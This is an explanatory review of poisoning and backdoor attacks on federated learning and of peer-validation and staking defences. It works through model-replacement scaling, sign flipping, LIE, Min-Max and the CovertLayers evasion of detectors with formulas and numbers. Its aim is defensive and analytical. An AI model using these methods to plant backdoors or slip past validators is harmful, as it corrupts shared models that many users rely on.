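# Poisoning attacks on collaboratively trained classifiers, and peer validation and staking as defences

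## How do many parties train one classifier, and whom must they trust?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A coordinating computer averages those changes into a shared model and sends it out for another round. Because the owners keep their data to themselves, nobody else can see how a contribution was produced. A participant can send a corrupted change that makes the shared model misclassify inputs for everyone who uses it, an attack called poisoning. Defences include peer validation, in which participants test one another's contributions and vote on them, and staking, in which participants put down deposits that they can lose for dishonesty.

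McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and intended it for phones. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the QuickType keyboard of iOS 13, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The survey also lists proposals to use it for reinsurance, drug discovery and health records.

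### One round of averaging

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test examples that it labels correctly. A neural network's answer depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the error on known examples. One of the classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. A decade later, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) tested *PoCQ*, a design for hospitals that want to train together, on a network of nearly the same layout and size. Small models are the norm in this literature. In *DICE*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier designs combining federated learning with a blockchain use models with tens of millions of parameters or fewer, compared with 340 million for BERT-Large, an early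 large language model.

Training runs in rounds. In the usual template, which Avent and colleagues set out, a server picks some participants and sends each of them the current parameters and a training program. Each participant trains on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the parameters it ends with and those it received. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round. On phones, 50 to 5,000 devices might take part in a round, and a model might need 500 to 10,000 rounds.

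McMahan and colleagues call their averaging rule federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the parameters that participant $k$ holds after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ participants in the round. A participant with more examples gets more weight.

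Suppose that one parameter stands at 0.50 and that three participants train on 100, 300 and 600 examples.

| Participant | Examples | Weight | Value after training | Update | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to 0.51, the new shared value. Adding the weighted updates to the old value gives the same answer: 0.50 + 0.01 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.51. The server repeats the sum for every parameter.

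The rule does not limit what a participant may send. If A sent 5.60 instead of 0.60, the shared value would be 1.01, although A holds only a tenth of the examples. Participants can also abuse the weights wherever these depend on self-reported example counts. By claiming 9,100 examples instead of 100, A would raise its weight from 10% to 91%. Abed and colleagues fault an earlier design, LBFL, for relying on such self-reported figures, which other participants can hardly check.

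Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often does not work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images each. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either classifier alone. Every round of federated averaging therefore starts all participants from the same parameters, and they depend on whoever supplies those parameters.

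### Data that differs from one participant to the next

Averaging also works best when the participants' data look alike. Data are called IID, short for independent and identically distributed, when each participant's examples are a random draw from the whole pool, and non-IID otherwise. Real data are rarely IID. Avent and colleagues give the examples of people who write the same words with a different slant, kangaroos that appear mostly in photographs from Australia and zoos, and users who attach opposite labels to the same sentence. Some participants also hold far more data than others. Most experiments imitate only one of these differences, the uneven mix of labels, as in the kangaroo example.

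McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case of unevenly divided data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They sorted the 60,000 training images by digit, cut them into 200 slices of 300 and gave two slices to each of 100 participants, so most participants had only two digits. In one configuration, the classifier took 20 rounds of training to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled before being divided, and 229 rounds when they were sorted.

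Later work mostly uses a dial instead. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each participant's class mix $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

The vector $p$ is the class mix of the whole population, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. With a very large $\alpha$, every participant has the same mix as the population. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each participant ends up with examples of a single class. Hsu and colleagues spread the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class CIFAR-10 set over 100 participants and had five of them report in each round. Accuracy fell to around 35% as the skew grew, compared with 86% for training on pooled data. When the server carried over part of the updates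 from earlier rounds, accuracy stayed above 75%.

There is no agreed scale for $\alpha$. Abed and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and call it moderate skew, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same value to study "severe" heterogeneity. The value of $\alpha$ is therefore a better guide than the label when comparing two defences on non-IID data.

Skew affects security as well as accuracy. An honest hospital with an unusual mix of patients will send an unusual update, and a test for unusual updates may reject it as poisoned. Abed and colleagues count this confusion among the main weaknesses of earlier defences.

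### Why the server needs trust

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients (participants) must still place "some trust" in the server. Participants rely on it to send everyone the same parameters, weight each update correctly and keep individual updates private, since an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, warn that an attacker who takes over the server can send every participant a harmful model. Participants may well load whatever they receive without checking it. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes they do and describes a malicious server that alters the parameters it sends out to reconstruct private training data from the replies.

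Even an honest server can fail, and then training stops. Avent and colleagues call the server a potential single point of failure and add that some groups may not have access to a reliable, powerful one. Competing companies, for instance, may not find a coordinator they all accept.

The server has no client update that it can safely use as a reference, because from its perspective every client could be malicious. *FLTrust* (2020) points out this problem and addresses it by giving the server a small clean dataset. Privacy protection makes the problem worse. Many systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the combined update but none of the individual ones. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) observe in *BaFFLe* that this protocol also makes clients unaccountable for the updates they send.

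### Three jobs and a shared ledger

Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, sort the alternatives by how much of the central server's role they keep. Some designs keep the server and record its work in a shared ledger. Others put regional coordinators under a global one. In the least centralised designs, participants exchange updates directly, without a coordinator.

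Without a server, the participants themselves must train the model, judge which updates should enter the average, and record those judgements so that everyone ends the round with the same model. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) gives these jobs to workers, validators and miners respectively, and reassigns the roles at random in every round. Once the record shows which updates were accepted, every device computes the average for itself.

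The record is usually a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold copies of and extend under common rules. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. Entries are added in groups called blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from any file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Altering an old entry therefore breaks the link to the blocks after it, which the other computers can detect. Anyone may join a permissionless blockchain, while a permissioned one admits only chosen members. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by the network's computers, for example to pay out a reward when a vote has passed.

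Model updates are too large to store on such a ledger. At four bytes per parameter, one update to a network of 1.66 million parameters is about 6.6 megabytes. Lin and colleagues keep the files in a separate storage network and put only their hashes on the blockchain. A participant whose file does not match its hash gets no reward.

In a hash commitment, a participant publishes the hash of its update or verdict before revealing the content, so it cannot change the content to suit what others have submitted. A committee is the subset of validators who judge a given update or round. Abed and colleagues derive each committee from the hash of the previous block, so a trainer cannot pick its own judges and anyone can recompute who they should be. Stake is either a deposit that a participant can lose or, for Chen and colleagues, a running total of its past rewards. Slashing takes away part or all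 of a deposit as a penalty.

Names for the jobs vary from one design to the next. The plain terms trainer, validator and block producer cover them all.

| Design | Trainer | Validator | Block producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | worker | validator | miner |
| Dong and colleagues | proposer | voter | the underlying blockchain's own operators |
| Lin and colleagues | worker | validator, who also averages | the underlying blockchain's own operators |
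| Abed and colleagues | worker | peers assigned to the worker | a leader whom a lottery picks |

The word "validator" has a second meaning. On Ethereum, a large public blockchain, validators propose and check new blocks, as the network's documentation explains in *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*. They don't test classifiers. Chen and colleagues use "miner" for the block-making role to keep the two roles distinct.

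Someone also has to choose the model and the training settings, and Avent and colleagues doubt that a group can do so without some trust in a central authority. Lin and colleagues have a paying customer, the requester, supply the initial model and a dataset for testing updates, and they assume that the requester has no reason to sabotage its own order. In Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain*, Dylan Yaga of NIST says "You do need trust", though not in a third party such as a bank. Dong and colleagues note that a blockchain can partly remove the threat to the server, but clients can still upload harmful updates.

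### Ways to cheat

Designers mostly assume the blockchain is sound and worry about the people and machines that use it. Lin and colleagues, for example, assume that trainers and validators are self-interested and will break the rules if they gain from it. An honest participant may also break the rules unknowingly if an attacker takes over their device.

A trainer can poison the model by corrupting its own training data or its update, either to lower accuracy in general or to plant a backdoor. Andreina and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier as one that gives the attacker's chosen label to the attacker's chosen inputs and behaves normally on everything else.

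Dong and colleagues count a validator's vote as dishonest if it approves an update the validator knows to be poisoned, or rejects one without any evidence against it. Rejecting updates without evidence in order to harm honest participants is called bad-mouthing. Abed and colleagues describe validators who collude in bad-mouthing to ruin a rival's reputation, push the rival out of the committee, and keep the rewards and influence for themselves.

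Trainers and validators can both copy. A trainer may resubmit its own old update or pass off somebody else's, and a validator may repeat another validator's verdict without running any test. This free-riding may do the model almost no harm, as Lin and colleagues note, but the copier collects rewards for work that others did. It also weakens the vote, because ten copies of a verdict give no more information than the original.

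Whoever writes the record can falsify it. Chen and colleagues consider miners who invent votes and attach fake validator signatures. *SettleFL* (2026), a protocol for paying participants, considers an aggregator that announces a correct list of contributions but then publishes one with some missing, or that publishes nothing, which blocks everyone's payment.

A participant may stall the whole round by not responding, even if it never makes a false statement, and the others cannot tell whether it crashed or stopped on purpose. Lin and colleagues therefore set a time limit on each stage, after which any active participant can halt the task.

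Where each identity has one vote, dishonest participants can also collude to outvote the honest ones. A single attacker can do the same by registering many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Tying influence to a deposit makes each extra identity cost money. eth2book.info's *Technical Overview*, part of a handbook on Ethereum, gives this as its first reason for requiring a stake.

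## How do corrupted updates cause misclassification?

A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the parameters, so anyone who can change the parameters can make a wrong label score higher than the right one. Federated averaging sets no limit on the updates participants submit, so any participant can do this.

### Lower accuracy or a hidden backdoor

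*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts poisoning attacks by the inputs the model gets wrong. Untargeted attacks lower accuracy on arbitrary inputs. Many papers call them Byzantine attacks, after the engineering term for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Backdoor attacks affect only chosen inputs. These inputs may share a natural feature, such as stripes behind a car in a photograph, or carry a mark the attacker adds, such as a small pattern stamped onto the image.

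Andreina and colleagues measure a backdoor by its success rate on a set $X^*$ of the attacker's inputs, where $f$ is the classifier and $y_t$ the label that the attacker wants:

$$\frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

Only the attacker knows $X^*$, so a defender cannot compute this figure. Accuracy on clean images is a poor substitute. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, ran a backdoor attack named Neurotoxin against two defences, with one attacker among the ten participants in a round. The backdoor worked on 94% of the attacker's inputs under the first defence and 1% under the second, but accuracy on clean images was 94.5% in both cases.

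An untargeted attack lowers accuracy, but its victims may not recognise it. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy if every participant were honest. If an attacker holds it at around 80%, the provider has nothing to compare it with and may assume that 80% is the best the model can do. The researchers add that a rival company could profit from a drop of that size.

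### Poisoned data

Researchers speak of data poisoning when an attacker corrupts its training data, and of model poisoning when it writes the bad update directly.

Label flipping is the standard form of data poisoning. The attacker leaves the images unchanged but changes their labels according to a fixed rule. With an even number $C$ of classes, numbered from 0, class $y$ becomes class $C-1-y$. Among the ten digits, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 becomes an 8, and so on. Training on these mislabelled images pushes the parameters towards wrong answers. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues also built a version that uses some knowledge, in which the attacker trains a stand-in for the shared model on whatever honest data it has and gives each image the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. This version was somewhat less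 effective when the stand-in had a different architecture from the real model.

On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the more flipped examples a participant trains on, the longer its update becomes and the more errors it causes. An attacker can create more examples by making slightly noisy copies of the ones it has, since nobody else can see its data.

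Data poisoning is more limited than model poisoning because the attacker can only send updates that some training run could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of training examples can make that slope 5, but a participant that writes its own update can enter a 5.

### Noise and reversed signs

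The crudest form of model poisoning is Gaussian noise. The attacker trains normally and then adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every parameter. Averaging dilutes the noise. If $m$ of $n$ equally weighted participants add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged parameters carry noise with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{m}}{n}$$

The damage therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, and the published experiments use very different values. Chen and colleagues tested their 2021 blockchain design, VBFL, by dividing the MNIST digits at random among 20 devices, three of which added noise with a standard deviation of 1. By the formula, every parameter of the shared model then received noise with a standard deviation of about 0.087 in each round. They report that their defence reached 87% accuracy, 7.4 times the undefended result, so the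 undefended model was about 12% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

Five years later, Abed and colleagues also simulated 20 participants with a network of about the same size, but their four attackers used noise of 0.004. Averaging reduces this to about 0.0004, some 200 times less than in the VBFL experiment. The images came from PathMNIST, a set of small pictures of colon tissue in nine classes. Undefended averaging lost about half a point of accuracy on IID data and 2.9 points on non-IID data. Even the 2.9-point loss may have little to do with the noise, because halving $\sigma$ left accuracy slightly lower, at 74.3% instead of 74.7%. Abed and colleagues conclude that noise on this scale is not what limits accuracy.

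Sign flipping does more harm with less effort. The attacker trains honestly and multiplies the whole update by −1, so the update points away from what it learned and is exactly as long as before. Suppose that all participants would have sent the same update $u$. If $m$ of $n$ flip theirs, the average is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2m}{n}\right)u$$

With four sign-flipping attackers among 20 participants, each round moves the model only 60% as far as it should. With ten, the model doesn't move, and with more than ten it moves backwards. In the PathMNIST experiment, four such attackers lowered the performance of undefended averaging by 3.2 points on IID data and 9.6 points on non-IID data. Honest updates agree less when participants' data differ, so the flipped updates probably cancel more of what the honest ones have in common.

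### Attacks that imitate honest updates

Noise and sign flipping are blind attacks, because the attacker looks only at its own update. A defender that compares updates has a good chance of noticing them. In an informed attack, the attacker starts from the honest updates and searches for the most harmful update that still resembles them. These attacks usually target aggregation rules such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which replace the plain average and ignore updates or values that lie far from the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues formulate the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the distance between the aggregate of the honest updates alone and the aggregate that includes the poisoned ones.

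"A little is enough", or LIE, exploits the spread among honest updates. For each parameter the attacker computes the average $\bar u$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the honest updates, and sends

$$u' = \bar u + z\,s$$

The attacker chooses the multiplier $z$, based on the numbers of honest and dishonest participants, so that $u'$ stays inside the range where most honest values lie. A small shift can be enough because honest updates often vary by more than the size of their average. Suppose that 16 honest participants want to change a parameter by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $z = 1$, four attackers each send −0.01 + 0.05 = +0.04, and several honest participants may well have sent similar values. The average over all 20 is (16 × −0.01 + 4 × 0.04) / 20 = 0, so the parameter does not move.

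Min-Max works with whole updates instead of single parameters. The attacker picks a harmful direction $\omega$ and goes as far along it as it can without becoming an outlier:

$$u' = \bar u + \gamma\,\omega, \qquad \max_i \|u' - u_i\| \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \|u_i - u_j\|$$

The attack searches for the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the poisoned update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The poisoned update can still be farther from the honest average than any honest update is. For example, if two honest updates lie 2 units apart, each is 1 unit from their midpoint. A poisoned update can lie 1.73 units from the midpoint, at right angles to the line between them, and still be only 2 units from either one.

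In the Fang attack, the attacker must guess which aggregation rule the defence uses. For each parameter, the attacker checks whether honest participants' updates would raise or lower it, and pushes it the opposite way. The attacker then tries different strengths on a copy of the rule until it finds one that the rule accepts. Shejwalkar and colleagues find this attack stronger than LIE because it is tailored to the rule, but weaker than attacks that also tailor the direction to the dataset.

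In projected gradient ascent, the attacker reverses normal training by adjusting the parameters to increase the error on correctly labelled data. The attacker then shrinks the resulting update to the average length of honest ones and searches for the scaling that does the most harm under the aggregation rule in use.

All of these attacks need honest updates to imitate, and researchers disagree about how an attacker would get them. Abed and colleagues give their attackers every honest update of the round, which they call a deliberate concession because a participant in their protocol would see only a few. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider such access impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest participant and might miss the upload deadline. An attacker can instead estimate the honest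 updates by training normally on the data of the participants it controls, which is all that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow.

Abed and colleagues tested all five model-poisoning attacks against undefended averaging, with four attackers among 20 participants. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 78.83% on IID data and 77.57% on non-IID data over the last ten of 50 rounds. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

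| Attack | What the attacker has | Loss, IID | Loss, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | its own update | 0.55 | 2.92 |
| Sign flipping | its own update | 3.16 | 9.63 |
| LIE | all honest updates | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Min-Max | all honest updates | 3.33 | 2.02 |
| Fang | all honest updates and an assumed aggregation rule | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The attackers with the most information did some of the least damage. The paper gives no spread across repeated runs, so the losses of under a point may be chance. They are also small because LIE, Min-Max and Fang give up strength to resemble honest updates, which gains them nothing when nobody checks the updates. The same Fang attack did far more harm against the median, a rule that favours typical values, which lost 7.3 points on non-IID data.

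The small losses are therefore weak evidence that plain averaging is safe. An attacker that knows there is no check has no reason to limit the size of its update. Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply their poisoned update by a very large constant, such as $10^{20}$, and a single update of that size ruins the shared model.

### Replacing the model in one round

A ruined model is of no use to someone who wants a working backdoor. For that, the attacker can use the averaging formula to put a model of its own in place of the shared one. Andreina and colleagues write the formula as

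$$G' = G + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G)$$

$G$ is the current shared model and $G'$ is the next one. Of the $N$ participants, $n$ take part in the round, and $L_i$ is participant $i$'s model after training. The global learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\lambda = N/n$, the plain average of the $n$ local models replaces the old model entirely.

The attacker first trains a model $X$ on a mixture of correctly labelled data and backdoor examples that carry its chosen label. The correct data keep $X$ accurate on everything else. To get $G' = X$, the attacker, as the last of the $n$ participants, solves the formula for its own update $U$:

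$$U = \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(L_i - G)$$

It usually doesn't know the second term, which is the sum of the honest updates. Late in training these updates are small and partly cancel out, so the attacker can leave them out:

$$U \approx \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G)$$

With 100 participants, ten chosen per round and full replacement, $\lambda$ is 100/10 = 10. The attacker multiplies its update by $N/\lambda$, which is also 10, and this cancels the division by ten in the average. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.53. It sends +0.30 instead of +0.03. If the nine honest updates add up to zero, the new value is exactly 0.53, and if each of them is +0.001, it is 0.5309. With $\lambda = 1$, the shared model would move only a tenth as far each round, and the attacker would need a factor of 100.

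Andreina and colleagues point out that one malicious participant in one round can be enough to plant a backdoor. However, a backdoor planted in the first rounds, when the model is still changing quickly, tends to disappear after a single round.

Where weights depend on self-reported example counts, a participant can get the same amplification by inflating its count. In *FedDefender*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) had one attacker among 20 participants stamp a 4 × 4 pixel square onto its training images of clothing. The backdoor did not take hold in the shared model when the attacker reported its true number of examples. They then let the attacker claim up to 20 times that number. If the other 19 participants hold equal amounts of data, a 20-fold claim raises the attacker's weight from 5% to 20/39, or 51%.

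An update with ten times the magnitude of the others is easy to spot, and later backdoor attacks try to avoid standing out. Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest updates seldom touch, so later training does not erase the backdoor. BC-Layers mainly changes the few layers that the backdoor depends on. In the distributed backdoor attack, several participants each plant part of a trigger pattern, and the attacker later uses the full pattern to activate the backdoor.

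Subramanian and colleagues ran these attacks and three others on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated 100 participants, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds, and one, three or four attackers per round depending on the attack. Against the existing defences they chose for comparison, the backdoors had success rates of 85% to 100%.

They also designed an attack, CovertLayers, to get past their own defence. The attacker never sees other participants' updates, so it trains a few honest models on its own machine as stand-ins to learn what normal updates look like. It then swaps layers between models to find which ones carry the backdoor. It reduces the change in those layers, adds noise to the others so that the change looks less concentrated, and shifts the whole update towards the average direction of the stand-ins' updates. If this weakens the backdoor too much, the attacker gradually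 scales back these adjustments. When updates were averaged without any defence, the backdoor succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker controls at least a tenth of the participants in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, consider such shares unrealistic for large systems. They found that earlier work on untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 participants, 20% to 50% of them dishonest, and included all of them in every round. A production system on phones has between thousands and billions of participants and picks a small fraction of them for each round. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

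Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, partly on grounds of cost, that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of participants for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the device's software, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which does. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep its software up to date with the app. The researchers think engineers who can do all that would make more money by stealing logins or committing bank fraud. For Gboard, 0.01% of participants is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

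When such a small share of participants is dishonest, most rounds include no attacker. If one participant in 10,000 is dishonest and the server picks 50 at random each round, an attacker is present in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning on phones is highly robust even with plain averaging.

That conclusion looks too strong for plain averaging, given the paper's own results. With 0.01% of participants sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction reports a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section reports a loss of about two points.

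The measure is also lenient, because it compares the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. A model that trained well for 200 rounds before an attacker wrecked it would still score well. Larger rounds also bring back much of the risk. If the server picks 5,000 phones per round, as the biggest deployments may, the chance that at least one attacker is among them rises to 39% per round.

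The claim is much better supported for systems with a basic defence. When the server limited the length of every update, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets at realistic shares of attackers, and more elaborate rules did no better.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues extended the critique to backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had not examined. They object to experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if a system picks ten of its 100 participants at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round. They tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, with 1% to 10% of participants dishonest, random selection and no scaling of updates. Participants also differed in data, computing speed and connection quality. They averaged the backdoor's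 success over the last tenth of training so that an unusual final round would not decide the result.

Under the usual idealised conditions, several of the attacks worked almost everywhere. Under the stricter ones, results depended on the dataset. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, one attack remained effective, while three others, including Neurotoxin and model replacement, were much weaker at every share of attackers. On Purchase, the distributed backdoor attack reached a high success rate at one share of attackers, but accuracy on normal inputs also collapsed there, which would have revealed the attack. More attackers did not always make a backdoor stronger. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, however, several attacks still succeeded often.

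These results concern systems without any defence, which seem to be common. Eleven of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list offer no protection against poisoning. The shares of 1% to 10% in these results are also 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning.

Other researchers look for attacks that need fewer hijacked participants or less coordination. According to *XFED* (2026), a successful attack on a real system typically takes about 20% of the participants. To reach such numbers, the attacks MPAF and PoisonedFL register fake participants instead of hijacking real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis because they think a provider that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that first. *XFED* instead studies attackers who do not communicate with one another. It argues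 that coordination requires a command server, whose discovery could end the attack, and that hospitals and companies monitor their systems too closely for one intruder to control several of them at once.

Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise consider model poisoning unlikely among small groups of organisations, because members sign contracts, employ professional IT staff, and would risk legal action if they cheated. They tested only data poisoning for such groups and found it completely ineffective, even when updates were combined by plain averaging.

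Those arguments depend on the attacker being an outsider who must break into somebody else's machine. In a network without a central server, each trainer runs its own software, so it can write any update it likes with no extra effort. If anyone can join the network, there may also be no contract to enforce. Random selection offers little protection in small groups where everybody trains in every round. One dishonest participant among 20 is 5% of the total, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones.

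## How can peers test an update they did not train?

A validator receives an update as a long list of numbers and never sees the data used to produce them. The validator can compare the numbers with other participants' updates, or load them into a copy of the model and check how well that copy classifies images the validator holds. Either way, it is hard to tell a poisoned update from an honest but unusual one.

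### Comparing updates with one another

The simplest defences replace the average with a rule that gives extreme updates little influence. Krum measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours. With $n$ participants, of whom $f$ are dishonest, the score of update $u_i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. Krum applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model and discards all the others. The coordinate median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

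Suppose five participants propose to change a parameter by +0.01, +0.02, +0.03, +0.04 and +5.00. The plain average is 1.02. The median is 0.03, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops the highest and lowest values.

The rules stop an attacker who sends enormous numbers, but they cope badly with honest participants whose data differ. Abed and colleagues tested all three in their PathMNIST simulation, with four attackers among 20 participants. They let the rules use every update of the round and told Krum and the trimmed mean how many attackers there were, which nobody would know in a real network. On non-IID data, Krum averaged only 46.0% accuracy over five attacks and one clean run, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging. Even in the clean run it reached only 45.5%, because it keeps one participant's update per round and no single participant had a representative mix of classes.

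The median and the trimmed mean came close to plain averaging, at 72.5% and 74.0%, but gave little protection against sign flipping. When four participants reversed their updates, both rules and plain averaging ended at about 68%.

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* against removing a fixed number of outliers. The number of attackers is unknown, and random selection will put more of them in some rounds than in others, so a cautious operator must remove many more updates than there are attackers on average. Participants with rare data may then never influence the model. FedVal instead scores each update on a small validation set held by the server, and as few as ten examples per class can be enough. The researchers report that the method works even when 80% of the participants in training are malicious. However, it depends on a trusted server with clean data, which a serverless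 network lacks.

Other rules check several properties of an update at once. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) describes SignGuard, which uses two filters. The first divides the length of each update by the median length and keeps the update if the ratio falls within a set range. The second picks some parameters at random, counts how many of them each update would raise or lower, groups updates with similar counts, and keeps the largest group. The server takes the updates that pass both filters, shortens any that are longer than the median, and averages them. Sign flipping swaps the counts of positive and negative changes, so the second filter can detect it, but only if honest updates contain clearly more of one sign than the other.

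### Testing accuracy on the validator's own images

A more direct approach is to measure how the update changes the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues planned for each validator in VBFL to compare the shared model with a trainer's updated model on the validator's own test images, and to reject the update if accuracy fell by more than a set tolerance. They tried this on 20 devices, three of which added noise to their updates. Validators could not tell the attackers from the honest trainers at any of the tolerances tried, which included 1, 10 and 20 percentage points.

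To find out why, they ran ordinary federated averaging three times with 20 honest devices and tracked the accuracy of individual devices. Whenever a device started training the shared model on its own images, accuracy dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the device's data). Accuracy was still well below the shared model's after all five epochs of the round, and recovered only when the server averaged the devices' models again. Honest updates therefore look harmful when a validator compares them with the shared model, because the validator is comparing a model trained further on one device's data with an average of 20 devices' models.

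Chen and colleagues changed the comparison. In each round, the validator first trains the shared model for one epoch on its own data, which causes the same drop in accuracy. It then computes

$$d = A_v(\text{validator's own model}) - A_v(\text{trainer's model})$$

where $A_v$ is accuracy on the validator's test images, and rejects the update if $d$ is greater than 0.08. If the validator's own model reaches 85%, for example, it accepts a trainer's model that reaches 80% and rejects one that reaches 70%.

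Chen and colleagues chose the 0.08 threshold by running the system for 30 rounds, logging $d$ for every pair of trainer and validator, and looking for a value that separated the attackers from the rest. Most of the attackers' values were above 0.08. They acknowledge that a real validator has no log that identifies the attackers. They suggest that devices could learn a threshold from their own past updates, but leave this for later work.

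The 87% accuracy reported for VBFL is a best case, because it was measured with the same kind of network, data and attack used to set the threshold. The validators' task was also easier than usual, because each device tested on the entire MNIST test set of 10,000 digits, far more than a typical participant would have.

Even so, accuracy was about ten points lower than without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the 15% of training images on the attackers' devices, which the shared model never properly learned from. The missing images seem unlikely to explain much of the gap, because they were a random sample of the same ten digits everyone else had. Noisy updates that stayed below the threshold are at least as plausible a cause.

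Abed and colleagues describe a similar test in LBFL. Each validator trains the received model for one epoch on a small local dataset. The trainer's score combines the result with the numbers of examples and epochs that the trainer reports, and the trainer can overstate both. VBFL validators don't use these reported numbers when they vote, but the system uses them to calculate a trainer's reward once its update has passed.

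Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Sentinel*, do without a common verdict. Every participant checks the models it receives and computes its own average in three steps:

1. It compares each model with its own, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It drops models that score below a threshold.
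2. It measures the loss of each remaining model on a few hundred of its own validation examples. Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Models that do worse than the participant's own get less weight.
3. It shrinks any layer whose numbers are larger overall than those in its own model, in case a scaled-up backdoor has passed the earlier checks.

The weight in the second step is

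$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(l_j - l_i,\,0)}{l_i}\right)$$

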